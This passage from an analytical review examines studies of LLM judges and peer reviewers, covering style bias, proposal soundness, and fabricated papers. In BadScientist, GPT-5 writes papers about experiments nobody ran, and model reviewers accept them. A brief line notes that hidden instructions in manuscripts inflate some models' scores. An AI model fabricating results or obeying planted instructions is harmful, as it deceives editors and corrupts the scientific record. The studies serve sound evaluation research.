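|(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

The plain version's score cancels out, which leaves |J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|. The SBI is the average absolute difference, in points, between the scores of a restyled idea and its paraphrase, and a lower value is better. Because the difference is absolute, the SBI can't show whether hype raises or lowers scores.

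The SBI also counts random variation as bias. Suppose a judge has no style preference, but its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point. Its scores for two equally good versions would then differ by 0.56 points on average, almost exactly the average SBI of the judges in this study. The difference between the scores for the paraphrase and the plain version would show how much of the SBI comes from ordinary rewording.

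The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which J(stronger) > J(weaker). The pairs compare enriched with plain, plain with hollow, and plain with flawed.

The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which J(sound and plain) > J(weak and hyped). Higher is better for both rates.

Equal scores count as failures in both rates, so a rate of 0.5 does not necessarily mean the judge was guessing. For example, a judge might score the better version higher in 50% of pairs, score both versions the same in 40%, and score the worse version higher in 10%. Its rate would be 0.5, even though it was right in five out of six pairs where its scores differed. A judge that gave every idea the same score would have a perfect SBI of 0, but both its rates would also be 0. OpenReviewer, a small model trained to write scientific reviews, came close to this when it had the fixed literature,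 with an SBI of only 0.078 and 0 for both rates.

### Results for the four general judges

Direct judging averaged an SBI of 0.566, an SRR of 0.504 and an AWR of 0.554 across four general-purpose models and the three literature settings, but the individual judges differed widely.

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
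| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Llama lowers the averages substantially. Without it, they would be 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70. Its rates are far below 0.5, so it must have rated many pairs as ties or chosen the weaker version. None of the four models was a leading one in 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges available.

The smallest Qwen model did much better than the larger one at recognizing substance, possibly in part because of ties. The larger model's scores changed less when the style changed. If they also changed less when the substance changed, it would have scored more pairs as ties.

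The gap is too big for sampling error to explain, even though the paper understates that error. The "standard error" printed beside each rate p equals p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance for 100 comparisons, so each rate seems to come from about 100 comparisons. The true standard error is the square root of that variance, or about 0.05 for rates near 0.5.

The paper's title, which says that style wins and substance loses, overstates these results. If hype usually outweighed substance, the judges should have done worse when the weak idea was also the hyped one, but three of the four did slightly better on those pairs. This doesn't show that hype hurts an idea, because the two sets of pairs differ in other ways too, but it is hard to reconcile with the title.

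In the AWR, as in the 2015 profundity sentences, the weak idea is always the hyped one, so a model can score well just by marking down hype. The hollow versions in the SRR also keep their persuasive wording. A better test would add hollow ideas in plain words and compare them with sound ideas in grand words.

Part of the SBI may not be an error, because clarity partly depends on wording, and style affected the clarity scores most, moving them by 1.185 points. If that figure covers the same judges as the overall average, the scores for the other four criteria moved by only about 0.41 points on average.

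Giving the judges retrieved papers didn't help them recognize substance. The average SBI fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but the SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. The judges' scores probably moved closer together, which reduces the effect of both style and substance.

### Asking the judge to allow for style

Ji and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, they asked the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. In the other two, they gave the judge notes from a second model on the idea's style, how far it departed from neutral wording, and how to avoid a biased score. The second model was a strong general-purpose model in one case and a detector trained for the task in the other.

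| Method | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Asking the judge to allow for style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from a general model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from the trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Asking the judge to allow for style made little difference on average, but the effect varied between judges. The SRR of Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.46 to 0.73, while those of Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek fell. A user would have to test the instruction on a particular judge before relying on it.

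Notes from the general model seem to have made the judges mark down hyped ideas regardless of their substance. With these notes, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the sound, plain idea in every pair, but its SRR dropped from 0.80 to 0.50 and its SBI doubled, which shows the weakness of the AWR in practice.

The detector is a small model based on Qwen3.5-4B. During training, a judge scored each idea twice, once with ideal notes on the idea's style and once with the detector's notes. This gave two probability distributions over the judge's output, P_T and P_S respectively. Training adjusted the detector, but not the judge, to reduce the KL divergence KL(P_T ‖ P_S), which measures how far P_S is from P_T.

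The detector improved both rates for all four judges, and Llama's AWR rose from 0.12 to 0.94. But it made two judges' scores more sensitive to style, with the SBI rising from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The detector mainly helped the judges separate strong ideas from weak ones, possibly because it learned to recognize hollow and flawed rewrites as types of text. If the ideal notes identified these types, the judge only had to follow the label. The detector might then do much worse on hype written by people, or on weak ideas that nobody had weakened on purpose.

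### Changes to the shortlist

A change in score matters only if it affects which ideas are selected. The researchers ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the top of the plain list. The share of ideas that changed was 4.6% in the top 5 and 15.9%, or about five ideas, in the top 30.

Some of this change would happen with any rewording. But the comparison also misses the most obvious advantage of hype. All the ideas in a list had the same style, so an equal bonus for each would not change their order. In real submissions, only some ideas are hyped, and those would move up. Restyling one idea at a time and leaving the other 599 plain would measure this effect.

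Two people also checked whether the rewrites had kept the substance of the ideas. They found that 93.1% of 320 pairs had. A breakdown by style gives 92.5% of 240 pairs, probably because it leaves out two of the styles. The most heavily hyped rewrites did worst, keeping the substance in 87.5% of cases, and the annotators considered the quality unchanged in only 82.5%. In the remaining cases, a judge may have been right to change its score. The check covered the rewrites meant to preserve the substance, so it can't confirm that the flawed versions had serious flaws.

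### Sound and unsound proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find naturally occurring flaws in research proposals before anyone runs an experiment. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and kept 1,099 whose reviewers were confident and largely agreed about soundness. Reviewers had rated 641 of these sound and 458 unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results.

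Twelve models classified each proposal as high or low in rigor. With the standard prompt, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. A strict prompt, which told them to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigor was clear, reduced this to 19.9%, but it also reduced approvals of sound proposals from 91.8% to 36.2%.

| Model | Standard prompt: unsound approved | Standard prompt: sound approved | Strict prompt: unsound approved | Strict prompt: sound approved |
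|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The gap between the two approval rates is a rough measure of discernment. It averaged 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models approve too few proposals instead of too many, but their discernment stayed about the same on average, though it changed a lot for individual models. Llama approved nearly everything with the standard prompt, so its gap was only 1 point, but it grew to 15 with the strict prompt. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap with the standard prompt, but it rejected every proposal with the strict one, so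 its gap fell to zero. A model that scored or ranked the proposals would be more useful than one that only approved or rejected them, because an editor could then choose the cutoff.

The models' average gap is also very small. Ho and colleagues tried a simple rule based only on a proposal's length, and it approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the unsound ones. That gap of about 22 points is wider than the models' average, though the researchers used the labels to set the rule's cutoff, which gave it some advantage.

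### Whether people can tell from the proposal alone

The ICLR reviewers read complete papers, so they may have marked some down for results that were not in the text given to the models. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text as the models, with one researcher per proposal. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved of those in the same set that were unsound according to the reviewers' labels.

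The published percentages imply that the experts approved about 58% of the proposals that the ICLR reviewers had rated sound and 8% of those rated unsound, a gap of 50 points. The widest gap for any model on the same proposals was 38 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The proposals evidently contain information about soundness that the models miss. But the experts also rejected about two fifths of the proposals that the reviewers had rated sound, so both sets of labels are open to dispute.

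### Noticing a flaw and approving anyway

Models do detect gross errors. When the researchers took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, the share that GPT-5.4 approved fell from 77% to 1%.

When a flaw is subtler, a model may identify it and still approve the proposal. One unsound proposal claimed that a speech-processing system would be more efficient if it learned from sound and video but ran on only one of them, yet the plan listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 called the omission "important" and still rated the proposal highly. Claude Opus 4.6 also identified it, but suggested that the measurements "may be implicitly covered". Both praised the familiar datasets and the number of comparisons. Some models responded similarly to the impossible mechanics problems.

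The standard prompt may encourage this. It describes low rigor with terms like "fundamental flaws" and offers no middle category, so a model can reasonably rate a proposal with moderate flaws as high rigor. GPT-5.4's response listed the forced choice as a reason for approving another unsound proposal.

Polished writing is not the main reason the models approve unsound proposals. They approved 71.4% of the unsound proposals from papers whose reviewers gave the writing a low score, compared with 76.7% from papers with the best writing. However, extracting the proposals from the papers may have removed much of the difference in style.

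RLHF and similar training don't seem to be the cause either. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B approved 81.0% of the unsound proposals, and the version trained to follow instructions approved 80.8%. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between the two Llama-2 models in the profundity experiment, but it also covers only one pair. Larger Qwen models approved more proposals of both kinds. From the 2-billion-parameter model to the 35-billion one, approvals rose from 69% to 81% for unsound proposals and from 72% to 93% for sound ones. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, so the larger model was better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, though it was also more biased toward approval. This improvement qualifies Ho and colleagues' conclusion that size doesn't solve the problem.

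### Novelty and later success

Overrating grand ideas would do less harm if they tended to succeed. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model generate 200 research ideas, half of them using papers from before June 2023. Jiang then searched for similar papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its most successful match. Of the ideas generated using earlier papers, 81% had a match, compared with 42% of the others. But the LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

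The judge also rated the ideas written without literature as more novel. Within the literature-based group, novelty ratings correlated negatively with later success (−0.29). Jiang describes the overrated ideas as "grand but vague". One of them, a game-theoretic framework for alignment among multiple AI systems, scored 8 out of 10 but matched nothing.

This measure is biased against original ideas, which are less likely to resemble what other people publish. The negative correlation may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the judge's preferences. The generating model's training data also ran until December 2023, so it may have included some of the "future" papers.

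Newer models seem to have a different problem, which is that they often disagree with experts about which research ideas are better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked 19 models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced safety researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The estimated agreement for other researchers was 77%.

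Novelty did not drive these choices. Baig and colleagues had five of the models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel. These ratings correlated weakly with the models' own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12) and more strongly with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), so if anything, the models gave novelty too little weight.

The five models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' average accuracy by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

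A "correct" answer is less meaningful here than in a test of soundness. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and the benchmark keeps only pairs with a confident rating and a clear difference in score. With 92 pairs, each model's result is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Models can be better at planning experiments than at choosing among proposals. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did better than a baseline from 24 human experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions. But the eight problems were already chosen, so the test did not measure whether the model could pick a problem worth solving.

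Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer to testing that choice. Six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers and ranked them before anyone ran them. Three model auditors later judged which experiments were most valuable, and the models' first choices matched those judgments more often than random picks would have. But the rankings did not clearly do better than taking the experiment that the model had written down first.

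## Peer review of fabricated and real papers

Unlike a research proposal, a finished paper reports results, and a reviewer usually can't check that the experiments behind them took place. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments that nobody had run, and had three other OpenAI models review them. The reviewers accepted between 32% and 82% of them, depending on the kind of paper and the pass mark.

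Like pseudo-profound text, fabricated papers test whether a reviewer can tell substance from style, because they appear to present evidence but have none. They are not pseudo-profound in the strict sense, because their claims are clear enough to be false.

### Papers without experiments

GPT-5 picked topics from across AI research. For each paper, it invented data, made figures and tables from the data, and wrote the text to match. Each paper used one of five kinds of manipulation or all five together, which made six setups. The published percentages imply about 100 papers per setup. GPT-5 got no feedback from the reviewers, so it couldn't tailor the papers to them.

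The reviewers were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all from spring 2025, and the panel's score was the average of their overall scores. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers had the same panel score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. The conference had accepted about 32% of its submissions, and a mark of 7 came closest to passing the same share of the sample. They also chose a looser mark of 6.667 so that ICLR had accepted at least half of the real papers that reached it.

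| Kind of manipulation | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| A show of statistical detail | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden error | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

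The two marks differ by a single point from one reviewer. A paper's score is the average of three whole numbers, so it needs a total of 21 points to reach 7 and 20 to reach 6.667. The headline figure of 82% uses the looser mark, and the stricter mark lowers it to 67%. The average over the six setups is 64% at the looser mark and 47% at the stricter one.

Even 47% is a bad result, because it shows that the panel failed to tell fabricated papers from real ones. The fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions in every setup, and about twice as well when they exaggerated their improvements. Upward bias alone can't explain this. If the panel had simply scored everything too high, the 200 real papers would have scored too high as well, and the pass mark would have risen to compensate.

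The failure is understandable, though, because a reviewer who takes reported results at face value should give a larger improvement a higher score. The panel took the results at face value, and GPT-5 could invent any result. The experiment also included no fabricated papers without manipulation, so it can't show how much any of the five techniques added to the effect of inventing good results.

### Raising a concern and passing the paper

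The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity. GPT-5 identified the reviews that did so, and Jiang and colleagues counted how many of them still gave the paper a passing score. The share was 26% to 52% for o3, 50% to 100% for o4-mini, and 0% to 75% for GPT-4.1, depending on the kind of manipulation.

Some of these percentages describe very few papers. The published figures imply that o3 raised concerns about roughly 180 papers and passed about a third of them. The other two reviewers each raised concerns about only 20 to 30 papers, of which o4-mini passed about four fifths and GPT-4.1 half. The three 100% results for o4-mini are each based on two to five papers.

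Giving a paper a passing score after raising a serious integrity concern makes little sense. Good points elsewhere can make up for a weak comparison or a missing reference, but not for invented results, because the paper's other merits depend on those results. The reviewers seem to have treated the concern as just another weakness. Models that approved research proposals after identifying an important flaw made a similar mistake.

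The concerns may have been mostly routine, which would be less damning. A reviewer may write that the gains look surprisingly large and that the authors should release their code, then recommend acceptance on the assumption that they will. GPT-5 alone classified which remarks were integrity concerns, and it may have included ones like these.

The researchers' own figures also suggest that the panel's concerns are weak evidence of fabrication. In a later test, the same panel reviewed a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers and raised concerns about 57% of those counted. That rate is higher than for any of the six kinds of fabricated paper, so unless the 50 fabricated papers were unusual, the panel must have raised concerns about real papers even more often.

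Jiang and colleagues recommend that no paper with an integrity concern be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides this rule. The rule would stop the contradiction, but at these rates more than half of all submissions would need a senior reviewer's attention.

### Asking reviewers to look for fabrication

The researchers used the same 100 papers to test two ways of helping the model reviewers detect fabrication. In the first, each model wrote its usual review and also had to assess whether the paper was at risk of being fabricated, with quotations as evidence. In the second, each model did only the assessment.

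| Reviewer | Review and check: fabricated papers caught | Review and check: real papers wrongly flagged | Check only: fabricated papers caught | Check only: real papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 8.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |

According to the paper's summary, detection barely beats chance. That is fair for five of the six results, but o3 did better when it also wrote a review. It judged 67% of the papers correctly, and it flagged fabricated papers 37 percentage points more often than real ones. Without the review, it flagged nearly every paper as fabricated, and the gap shrank to 14 points. GPT-4.1 made the opposite error and flagged almost none.

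Even o3's best result would be hard to use. If one submission in 100 were fabricated, o3 would wrongly flag about 54 real papers for each fabricated one it caught.

Adding the check also raised the panel's acceptance rate at the stricter mark from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues call this paradoxical and conclude that the reviewers' suspicions have little influence on their scores. But the figures cover both real and fabricated papers, so the extra papers accepted may have been real. The researchers had also set the pass mark using the original instructions. If the new instructions raised all scores slightly, the researchers should have raised the mark too.

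### Why a larger panel doesn't help

Editors usually deal with unreliable reviewers by asking several and combining their opinions. Jiang and colleagues prove that this makes a panel's decisions more consistent. For M reviewers whose errors are independent, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

Here σ² is the variance of one reviewer's scores for the same paper, a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores, and γ is the distance between the pass mark and the score that the panel would give on average. The chance of error falls exponentially as M grows. The guarantee is weak with three reviewers. If scores run from 1 to 10 and σ and γ are both one point, the upper limit on the error rate is 69%. With 30 reviewers, it is about 2%. The error rates in the researchers' simulations were far below these limits.

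However, a "wrong decision" in this proof is one that differs from what the panel would decide if all random variation were removed. It has nothing to do with whether the paper is sound. Suppose that reviewer m's score is

q + β + εₘ

where q is the score the paper deserves, β is a bias that all the reviewers share, and εₘ is random noise. Averaging M independent reviewers reduces the variance of the noise from σ² to σ²/M. It leaves β exactly as it was.

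A larger panel can make matters worse. In an invented example, a fabricated paper deserves a 3, but its impressive results add 4.5 points to every reviewer's score, so the expected score is 7.5. The pass mark is 7. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a single reviewer will pass the paper 69% of the time, a panel of three 81% of the time, and a panel of 30 almost always. Larger panels pass it more often because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes leads a single reviewer to reject it.

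The proof also assumes that reviewers make independent errors, which is doubtful for three models from one company. Using models from different companies only partly solves this problem. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

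Averaging more reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. If M reviewers each have error variance σ² and every pair has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), which never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.3, averaging eight reviewers reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more reviewers never raises that figure above 3.3.

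Even when pooled, the reviews by the models in Mueller's panels also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Letting the models read the authors' replies and discuss the paper made them change their minds together, so the shared errors remained. None of six remedies, such as choosing more varied models or discouraging conformity, restored independent judgment while also improving the scores. However, a single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another person's did. The problem comes from adding more models, and a conference that uses one model alongside several people avoids most of it.

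### The missing human reviewers

No human reviewed the fabricated papers. The pass mark came partly from human decisions about real submissions, but those can't show how often human reviewers would have accepted the fabricated ones. Jiang and colleagues left people out on purpose, to see what happens when models write and review papers without supervision. That is a reasonable aim, but *BadScientist* therefore can't show that models are easier to fool than the reviewers they might replace.

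Human reviewers may not do much better. They seldom have the time or data to repeat an experiment, and they can miss errors that are visible in the text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted. GPT-4 found some flaws of this kind.

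Models also find flaws that show in the text much more easily than invented results. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) planted logical contradictions in conference papers, and a review system built to read the manuscript closely before judging it found a large share of them. A careful fabricator leaves no contradictions, so detecting the fabrication requires the original data, the code or a repeat of the experiment. The *BadScientist* reviewers had none of these. With access to such material, both newer models and people might do much better than o3 did.

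### Complex abstracts and higher scores

Style might also sway the scores of honest papers. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for signs of this in 99,277 journal articles. UK universities had submitted the articles to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment in which at least two experts rated each piece of work from 1 to 4. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini) scored the same articles using the experts' instructions, but saw only the title and abstract.

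The main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

ChatGPT's scores rose with this grade in 23 of 34 fields. The experts' scores rose with it in nine fields and fell in six. The table shows the correlations in some of the fields where the difference was clear.

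| Field | ChatGPT's scores | Experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Agriculture | 0.322 | 0.177 |
| Psychology | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Engineering | 0.215 | 0.073 |
| Chemistry | 0.212 | 0.083 |
| Biological sciences | 0.113 | 0.013 |

The results for length were less uniform. ChatGPT gave higher scores to longer abstracts in 22 fields, including history (0.218) and philosophy (0.214), but lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine (−0.311). Medical journals often impose a strict word limit and a fixed structure, which may explain the result for clinical medicine. Experts' scores were related to length in only 15 fields, and in 12 of those they preferred shorter abstracts.

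None of these correlations is large. Even the one for clinical medicine corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in how ChatGPT ranked the articles.

These results also don't prove that complex wording causes higher scores, as Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge. Complex wording may be more common in the kind of research that ChatGPT scores highly for other reasons. An abstract about gene regulation needs longer words than one about a survey of library users, and earlier studies found that ChatGPT tends to score research using advanced statistics higher than surveys. A proper test would involve rewording an abstract and scoring both versions, as Ji and colleagues did with hyped research ideas.

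The comparison with experts has a further problem, because the REF's organizers destroyed the scores of individual articles. Kousha and Thelwall had to give each article the average score of the department that submitted it. Such a crude measure tends to correlate more weakly with everything, including complexity, which could explain part of the gap between the two columns.

The gap remained for 3,000 articles in health and life sciences for which Thelwall had estimated individual scores himself, at 0.329 against 0.124 in clinical medicine and 0.218 against 0.037 in public health. But one person's estimates are noisier than ChatGPT's scores, which were averaged over repeated runs.

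The humanities provide better evidence that experts and ChatGPT prefer different writing. In philosophy, experts tended to give lower scores to abstracts with a higher reading grade (a correlation of −0.112), while ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to abstracts with longer words (0.211). Noise weakens a correlation but doesn't normally reverse it.

ChatGPT's scores still contain useful information. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) found that they tracked REF results to some degree in every field except clinical medicine. The newer study found the strongest link with complexity in that same field. Models seem to match experts better when they see only the title and abstract than when they see the full text. Kousha and Thelwall suspect that the models rely on features unrelated to quality. Another possible explanation is that a paper's main claims are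 clearer in the abstract than in the full text.

### Where models and human reviewers differ

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 complete papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, then compared the models' reviews with the original human reviews.

Most of the models rated the papers higher than the human reviewers did, but the gap varied by model. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than the reviewers', while GPT-5.4 rated the ICLR papers about half a point lower. Nearly all the models expressed more confidence than the reviewers did, including some that gave low ratings.

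These differences would matter a great deal if papers were accepted at a fixed score. Llama gave 97% of the ICLR 2025 papers a score of 8 or more, which the researchers treat as the level for acceptance. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 87%, GPT-5.4 for 4%, and GPT-5.4 mini for none. The conference had rejected about a quarter of these papers, so a cutoff of 8 would not have separated the accepted papers from the rejected ones for any of the four models.

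Li and colleagues mainly report average differences, which measure bias and not discernment, so their results don't show that the models are bad at telling strong papers from weak ones. Their conclusion that models overrate weaker submissions in particular also calls for caution, because any reviewer whose scores are partly noise will tend to overrate the weakest papers and underrate the strongest.

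The models' written criticisms also differ in subject from those of human reviewers. Clarity made up a smaller share of the weaknesses that models listed, by 20 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for GPT-5.4. Several models devoted a larger share than humans did to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work, with a difference of 13 points for GPT-4.1 mini.

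A reviewer who seldom complains about unclear writing is poor at catching text that sounds deep but has no meaning. People often realize a passage is meaningless because they cannot follow it, whereas a model can usually produce some interpretation. This tendency would also make a model more tolerant of sound papers that are clumsily written, which would help authors who are not writing in their first language.

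Comparing the share of weaknesses that concern a given topic can mislead when reviews differ in length. Human reviews averaged 155 words, and the models' reviews averaged between 194 and 516. Suppose a person lists two problems with clarity among six weaknesses, and a model lists the same two among twelve. Clarity makes up a third of the person's list but only a sixth of the model's, even though both found the same problems with it.

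Length also affects the finding that models use a less varied vocabulary. The researchers measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total, a ratio that falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Length can't fully explain the finding, since Llama wrote shorter reviews than the other 11 models and still had the least varied vocabulary.

Hidden instructions in a manuscript can also raise the scores that some models give, although the GPT-5 models in this study mostly resisted them.

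### AI reviews at conferences and journals in 2026

In the largest official use of AI in peer review so far, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 conference. The AI reviews contained no ratings or recommendations, and they replaced no human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in several stages, could run code and search the web, and then criticized and revised its own review. It cost less than a dollar per paper.

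This arrangement uses a model's ability to find problems without relying on it to weigh them. To measure that ability, the researchers planted 783 errors in published papers. The system found 64% of them, while a single prompt to the same kind of model found 43%. The system did best on errors of technical correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The most common complaint in written comments was also that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

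In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical mistakes. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate more harshly than reviewers, this difference would make the AI reviews look better. It can't explain the whole advantage, because reviewers also rated the AI reviews higher, though by a smaller margin than authors did. The AI reviews may also have benefited from not including a score, since an author has less reason to resent a review that can't recommend rejection.

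*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers used 124 drafts by university faculty from a service that pays experts to comment on them, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors compared the reviews without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI reviews, which contained about a third as many incorrect claims, on every criterion. To check whether GPT-5.5 merely liked the style of another model, the researchers also had the human reviews rewritten in that style.

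Other comparisons had conflicting results. According to King and Worthington, human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, while two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In the Harvard study, the service's request was also for help with revising a draft, not for a decision about publishing it. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) makes this distinction and argues that decisions still need an accountable editor. The results of *BadScientist* support that view, because its reviewers could raise a reasonable doubt and still give the wrong score.

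Most rules for human reviewers make a similar distinction between help and judgment. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies in 2026. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. ICLR requires people to disclose any use of a model and holds them responsible for what they submit. The publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording of their reports but tells them not to share manuscripts with AI tools (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*).

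ICML also ran a randomized trial of its two policies. Kim and colleagues moved 1,686 papers at random from the permissive policy to the ban and compared them with the 15,191 that stayed. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing the process rated them very slightly higher, possibly because of their length.

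The trial is more reassuring about the policy than about the models, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. A detector of AI-written text classed as human-written 48% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban and 35% of the reviews from those assigned to the permissive policy.

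If the policy changed only that 13% of reviews, the trial could easily have missed an effect. A model that raised the score by half a point in each of them would have moved the average by less than 0.07 points, which is within the margin of error. The survey suggests a much larger difference in use (22.5% against 91.5%). If that is right, the trial rules out an average effect of more than about a tenth of a point. Either way, the trial tested limited assistance, not models that choose the score.

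To enforce its ban, ICML put a hidden watermark in each PDF that led most models to include two telltale phrases in any review they wrote. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that this caught 506 reviewers and that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to them. The method catches only people who paste in a model's text with little editing, so these cases are probably a small part of all violations.

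Several venues are trying uses that keep models further from the verdict on a paper. Kim and colleagues summarize a randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which a model gave reviewers feedback on their drafts. About 27% of those who received it revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised ones more informative. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a tool that flags weak reviews for language-processing conferences. NeurIPS offered authors AI feedback that reviewers could not see.

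NeurIPS is also testing models that assist reviewers directly. Its 2026 experiment randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with a model, or with a model and structured guidance, and the people who assess the reviews don't know which group each review came from. CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, plans to pilot several AI-assisted review tools for 2027. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress that people remain responsible for the outcome.

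All these official schemes leave the decision to people, so Shevlin's warning about journals with little human oversight applies mainly to unofficial use. A reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot and copies its score gives the editor what looks like an independent human opinion. If several reviewers of the same paper do this, the editor may take their agreement as confirmation.

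## Models that grade other models

People still decide which papers scientific conferences accept, but companies developing AI models often use one model's score without anyone reading the text it graded.

Language models grade other models in three settings. In a benchmark, an LLM judge scores answers from several models, and developers and customers compare the averages. In best-of-n selection, a model writes many answers to the same question and a judge picks the one to use. In training, a reward model or an LLM judge scores the model's answers. A bias toward impressive style distorts all three, but it does the most damage in training.

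### What a taste for style costs

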